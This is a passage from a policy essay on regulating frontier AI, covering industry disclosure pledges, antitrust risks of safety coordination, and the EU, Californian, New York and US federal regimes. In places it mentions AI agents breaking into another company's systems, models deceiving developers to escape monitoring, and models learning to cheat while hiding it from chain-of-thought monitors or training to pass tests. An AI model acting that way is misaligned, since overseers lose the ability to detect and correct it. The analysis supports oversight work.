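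The order of events fits the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic made a demanding promise, its closest competitor, OpenAI, made a similar one within hours, and both had begun to act on their promises within about two months. OpenAI's narrower terms also fit the suspicion that a rival will copy the visible part of a practice first.

But OpenAI faced other pressures besides Amodei's example. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, it had already let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and its own chief scientist had called for outside auditors six days before Amodei's essay. Anthropic's pledge probably affected the timing and the wording, since Altman used the same phrase about employee-like access. We can't tell from the sequence of events alone how much it affected the substance.

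Amodei doesn't claim that this example is enough. Anthropic could take only the first of his three steps by itself. He called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match it, and by November he was proposing legislation.

### Who should lead?

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting a competitor design the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written five days after Amodei's first essay, he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them whenever they got in the company's way. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and that Amodei was evidently not worried enough to delay the sale.

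Like Gyges, Karpf contrasts embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have the force of law behind them. He expects that, without such legal backing, evaluators will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. One reason he gives is pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the money, will eventually apply for a job there.

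Experience in other industries gives Karpf some support. Askell and colleagues compare INPO with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, and report that researchers generally consider INPO more successful. One possible reason is that INPO, unlike Responsible Care, has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The comparison involves only two programmes in very different industries, but it suggests that companies regulate themselves better when an outside body can punish them.

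Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei believes the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei asked for government requirements in the essay that Karpf criticizes. Karpf replies that Amodei wants only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as a mandate for tests it already performs. But any penalty for secrecy would burden an already open company least, even if Anthropic had opposed it. The better reason for caution is that the company proposing a rule also influences its details, such as who counts as an independent evaluator and how much a company can redact. A legislature could adopt the principle and write those details itself.

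Karpf also mentions an alternative that doesn't depend on the companies' proposals. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in enforcing regulations and holding companies liable for the harm their products cause. In the game, liability lowers the payoff of a secretive company whose product hurts someone. But liability works only after the harm has happened, and only if the victim can prove what caused it, which is difficult when nobody can explain what the model did.

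### The antitrust obstacle

The two companies in the game could escape it by signing a contract, each promising to be open if the other was. Real companies have to be careful about such promises because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law exists because some collective action problems between companies are good for everyone else. For example, ending a price war would help all the companies involved but hurt their customers.

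Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

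On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that they want triple damages and an injunction. Their case rests on the companies' public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies as the acceptance, and the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

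The allegation is unproven, and executives who each say they favour a slower pace haven't necessarily agreed on anything. But the case is a warning to any company considering announcing, as the game implies it should, that it will do something costly if its rivals do the same. A lawyer might advise it to say nothing, which would make it harder for companies to build the trust they need to cooperate.

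The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He fears that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The administration called the request "moat-digging" after AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

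A smaller exemption might attract less opposition. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a bill from July that would protect only AI companies that share information about threats. Senators Banks and Schiff, who are from opposite parties, backed the bill.

The companies may not need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the matter and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Hardly any wanted Congress to pass a special exemption. The most common view was that courts can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a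 cartel, but that government guidance would help. For instance, a company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

One expert warned that safety benefits should not be weighed against harm to competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

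The antitrust risk therefore depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a common way to count incidents, with each company publishing its own figures, would not limit what anyone could sell. Having an independent standards body write the definitions would reduce the risk further. An agreement to give up a more capable design because nobody can read it would be riskier. It is much closer to what the plaintiffs in California describe, since customers would get a less capable product than competition might have given them.

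Companies that each obey the same legal requirement face less legal risk, because following a law is not an agreement with a competitor. The plaintiffs themselves point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has compelled the four companies to do what they are accused of.

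## Laws and agreements that apply to all companies at once

A disclosure rule that binds every developer removes the advantage a company can gain by withholding information that its rivals disclose. The EU and California have such rules in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements.

| Instrument | Who it binds | What they must show, and to whom | Who checks | Penalty |
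|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documents to the AI Office on request; a summary of training data to the public | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office | The AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators | None of its own, but breaking it weakens a company's case that it obeys the Act |
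| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to a state office | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Safety frameworks to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
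| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; companies volunteer | Models, to the federal government, up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | None stated |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Auditors' reports, to a committee of the company's own board | An auditor the company chooses | None |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and systems built for one use, such as credit scoring. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it made the model, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra is one of these summaries.

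Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control among its examples. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training IBM's Granite model took about 5.66 × 10²³, less than 6 per cent of that, so the presumption doesn't apply to it.

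These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the escalating powers of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the company to comply, to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model.

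The two limits on fines are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The required documents include a description of the model's architecture, so by September the Commission could have asked OpenAI whether Astra used recurrent depth, a question outsiders could only argue about.

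According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

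Fines could take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the largest platforms have had to assess their risks since August 2023. Nearly three years later, in July 2026, the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for an inadequate assessment, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026). An AI company might release several generations of models in that time. The precedent is still useful, because assessing risks is also a central duty for developers of advanced AI models.

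### What an EU evaluator can see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the AI Office can examine a model. The Commission may require access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model. It may also require the company to let it inspect and change the system's state while the system is running, which seems to cover activations. This access can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees.

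On paper, these terms are broader than those OpenAI has agreed with any of its embedded assessors, and the company cannot negotiate them away. The Commission can also make a company stop logging evaluators' activity, which would help keep the test questions secret. OpenMined's pilot at Google needed encrypted hardware to do this.

If a fine would come too late, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it must make an initial finding that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

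The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but the best-qualified ones may have trouble showing that they are independent. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with AI companies. Under the regulation, experience inside the companies counts against such experts but does not automatically exclude them.

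The public may learn little from an evaluation, because the Commission must protect business secrets it obtains in its proceedings. De Laat recommended a similar arrangement, in which an oversight body sees everything and the public sees much less. Journalists and researchers will therefore depend on the Commission's judgement, much as they now depend on METR's.

This kind of access overcomes secrecy. It also lets evaluators study technical opacity, but only with the same imperfect interpretability tools that everyone else has.

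### The Code of Practice and less readable models

The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must prove compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, as Christoph notes, and Meta did not. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

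Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company adopts a framework for managing systemic risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model that could pose them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

The chapter also addresses technical opacity. A company's model report should describe material changes that affect systemic risk, including information relevant to whether its safeguards still work. The chapter gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that the Code also lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safety measures a company might adopt.

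Suppose a company's monitors caught 80 per cent of planted misconduct in its last model by reading the chain of thought, but catch only 40 per cent in its new one. The company should have a duty to tell the AI Office, which could then ask what other safeguards compensate for the decline. Without that duty, regulators might find out only if the company chose to report the decline in its system card, as OpenAI did with Astra.

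But the company does not have to keep the reasoning readable. It can still release the model if it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The public may not see that argument, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The report has to cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The root cause may be hard to identify when the model's chain of thought doesn't show why it acted as it did.

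Martino Lena (2026) raises a different problem in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The AI Office has to enforce the rules largely using definitions that companies choose for themselves. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. One company might stop after 100 tests without a failure and another after 3,000, although the first result is compatible with a failure rate 30 times higher. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, but a regulator would still have to decide which choices are unacceptable.

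### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Patašiūtė and colleagues report. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them.

High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the postponed rules would cover automated credit checks like the one that led to CK being refused. Article 13 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. A company probably could not meet this requirement by handing over a file of weights, because nobody can read them.

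This is the Act's clearest requirement that systems be understandable, and the amendment delayed it by 16 months for stand-alone systems. It is also unclear how strict the requirement will be in practice. If courts accept a simple imitation of the model as an interpretation, companies could comply by providing the kind of explanation that Busuioc and co-authors call a trap.

### California and New York

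California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and says how much outside evaluators were involved.

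The developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. It does not require an independent audit. The developer has to say how it used outside evaluators but doesn't have to give them any particular access.

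SB 53 touches on technical opacity in two places. A company's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The company must also report when a model deceives it to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the company can report only deception that it notices, and a steady decline in its ability to notice does not itself count as a reportable incident. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU Code's example about less legible reasoning.

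The EU Code and SB 53 overlap enough for a company to address much of both in a single document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like, drawing mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

For a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. If the authorities noticed one violation in four, California's fine would average at most $250,000 per violation, so it would outweigh only gains smaller than that. Bad publicity or an angry customer could easily matter more to such a company.

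New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version has the lower penalties shown in the table. It gives companies less time than California does to report most incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report every year. Like SB 53, it mainly addresses secrecy and doesn't require companies to build models that outsiders can understand.

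State laws also face federal opposition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to a December 2025 order that was meant to protect companies from "inconsistent and costly" state requirements. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but Congress could override them.

### A confidential federal framework

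On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the US government early access to the most capable models. The order states that it does not require licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

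Companies therefore have good reason to cooperate even without a stated penalty. But the public cannot see the framework. In a 9 September letter from the Washington advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to release it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions could end up in a model's training data, and details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. These reasons don't justify withholding what kinds of test agencies run, what result would delay a release, or whether agencies treat every company the same. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model was released because it passed a demanding test, because the test was easy, or because officials had no time to test it.

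It is also unclear whether the framework addresses technical opacity. Agencies could do much more in 30 days with a model's weights and chain of thought than in 30 days of sending it questions, but the public doesn't know which kind of access they get.

### The White House Accord

The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September is much easier to examine, because Trump published it. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

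1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

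The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's reaction suggests that part of the administration saw little need for a next step.

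The accord sets no deadlines. A company could spend a year choosing an auditor without breaking its promise, and nobody is responsible for deciding when a delay has become a refusal. The accord also sets no minimum access for the auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. The auditor reports to the board, so the public might never learn of an unfavourable report. Agreements much weaker than the one between OpenAI and its embedded assessors would probably satisfy the accord.

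Another, subtler weakness of the third layer is that the auditor checks whether monitoring works "as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company builds a monitor to flag any chain of thought that mentions cheating, an auditor could confirm that it does so even if the model has learned to cheat without mentioning it. The accord's reference to monitoring alignment is broad enough to include this problem, but the accord has no provision for companies to report when their models become harder to monitor.

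Even so, the third and fourth layers go beyond SB 53, which doesn't require an external auditor or a board committee. A law that made these layers compulsory, with dates and a public report, would be fairly strong.

### Proposals for a binding rule

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a federal regulator five days before the accord. According to Mills, their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could lead to a penalty of about $91 million. A daily penalty suits disclosure rules well because it grows for as long as a company withholds the information.

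By November Amodei was proposing legislation too. A law requiring embedded assessors would stop a company from withdrawing the assessors' access at will. It would also apply to companies that see no commercial benefit in inviting assessors.

Ferguson worries that regulation will keep new companies out. Legislators could reduce that risk by copying California's thresholds. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties even if it trained a very large model. But this exemption would also mean lighter supervision for a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on revenue alone would be a mistake.

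Lawmakers could meet Karpf's objection to a competitor designing the rules by starting from the EU's access rules instead of a contract that an AI company negotiated. A law that copied the present contracts would make their restrictions permanent.

Europe may adopt something similar without new legislation. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to advise the AI Office on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The AI Office can already demand employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but keeping staff inside a company continuously would be a larger step.

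None of these proposals would make a neural network readable. A legislature could require developers to report changes in monitorability, as the EU Code does, or forbid them to release a model above a certain level of risk unless monitors could detect a specified share of its misconduct. The second rule would give companies a direct reason to preserve readable reasoning or find a substitute. But it would require a reliable test, and developers' current measures of controllability and hidden reasoning are only proxies. A company might also train its model to do well on the test, so the regulator would need its own secret tests.

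### Too few inspectors

Regulators need people who can judge what companies send them. Just before the EU's powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put it at 38. Either figure is about one person for each company that received a request for information. METR has six people inside Anthropic alone, and at that rate the EU unit would need its entire staff to cover six companies.

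The unit has some help from the European Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from an Oxford computer scientist whom the Commission appointed as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who can tell a small team where to look. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But if AI continues to advance at its recent pace, the most important evaluations may come well before then.

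More staff would help most with secrecy, because a larger team can read more of a company's documents and logs and find gaps and inconsistencies that a smaller one would miss. They would help less with technical opacity, because officials can't look up the purpose of a weight that nobody understands.

### Models that never reach the market

A company's duties under EU law depend mainly on whether it places a model on the EU market. A company preparing a release has to consider risks earlier in the model's life, but one that keeps its best model for its own research may not have to report on it to the AI Office. This is a serious gap, given how much companies use models internally before releasing them.

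*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Act's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. Officials can now order access to a model, but they still have to know that the model exists and that something has happened.

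California does better by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and the developers write them, so the office would need another source of information to catch an omission. The White House Accord also covers models during training, but it gives the government no role.

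### Developers in other countries

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so DeepSeek and Alibaba have the same basic duties as OpenAI when they offer models there. But a company with no offices or assets in Europe might ignore a fine. The Commission can also order a company to stop offering a model, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

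American arrangements have less reach. All six signatories of the accord are American companies, and the US government has less leverage over a Chinese developer's release plans than over Anthropic's. American companies can therefore argue against accepting burdensome rules alone, just as a single company has a reason not to disclose alone.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, and how their algorithms work, when officials inspect them. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they exclude models that a company only develops or uses internally. Regulators in Brussels and Washington do not automatically receive what Chinese officials learn, and they have no right to repeat the inspection.

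Foreign overseers can examine some Chinese models more freely than the leading American ones. Anyone can download the weights of many DeepSeek and Alibaba models and run white-box experiments on them without the developer's permission. Overseers would still need the developer's cooperation or an agreement between governments to learn what the developer trained a model on or whether it keeps a stronger one for itself.
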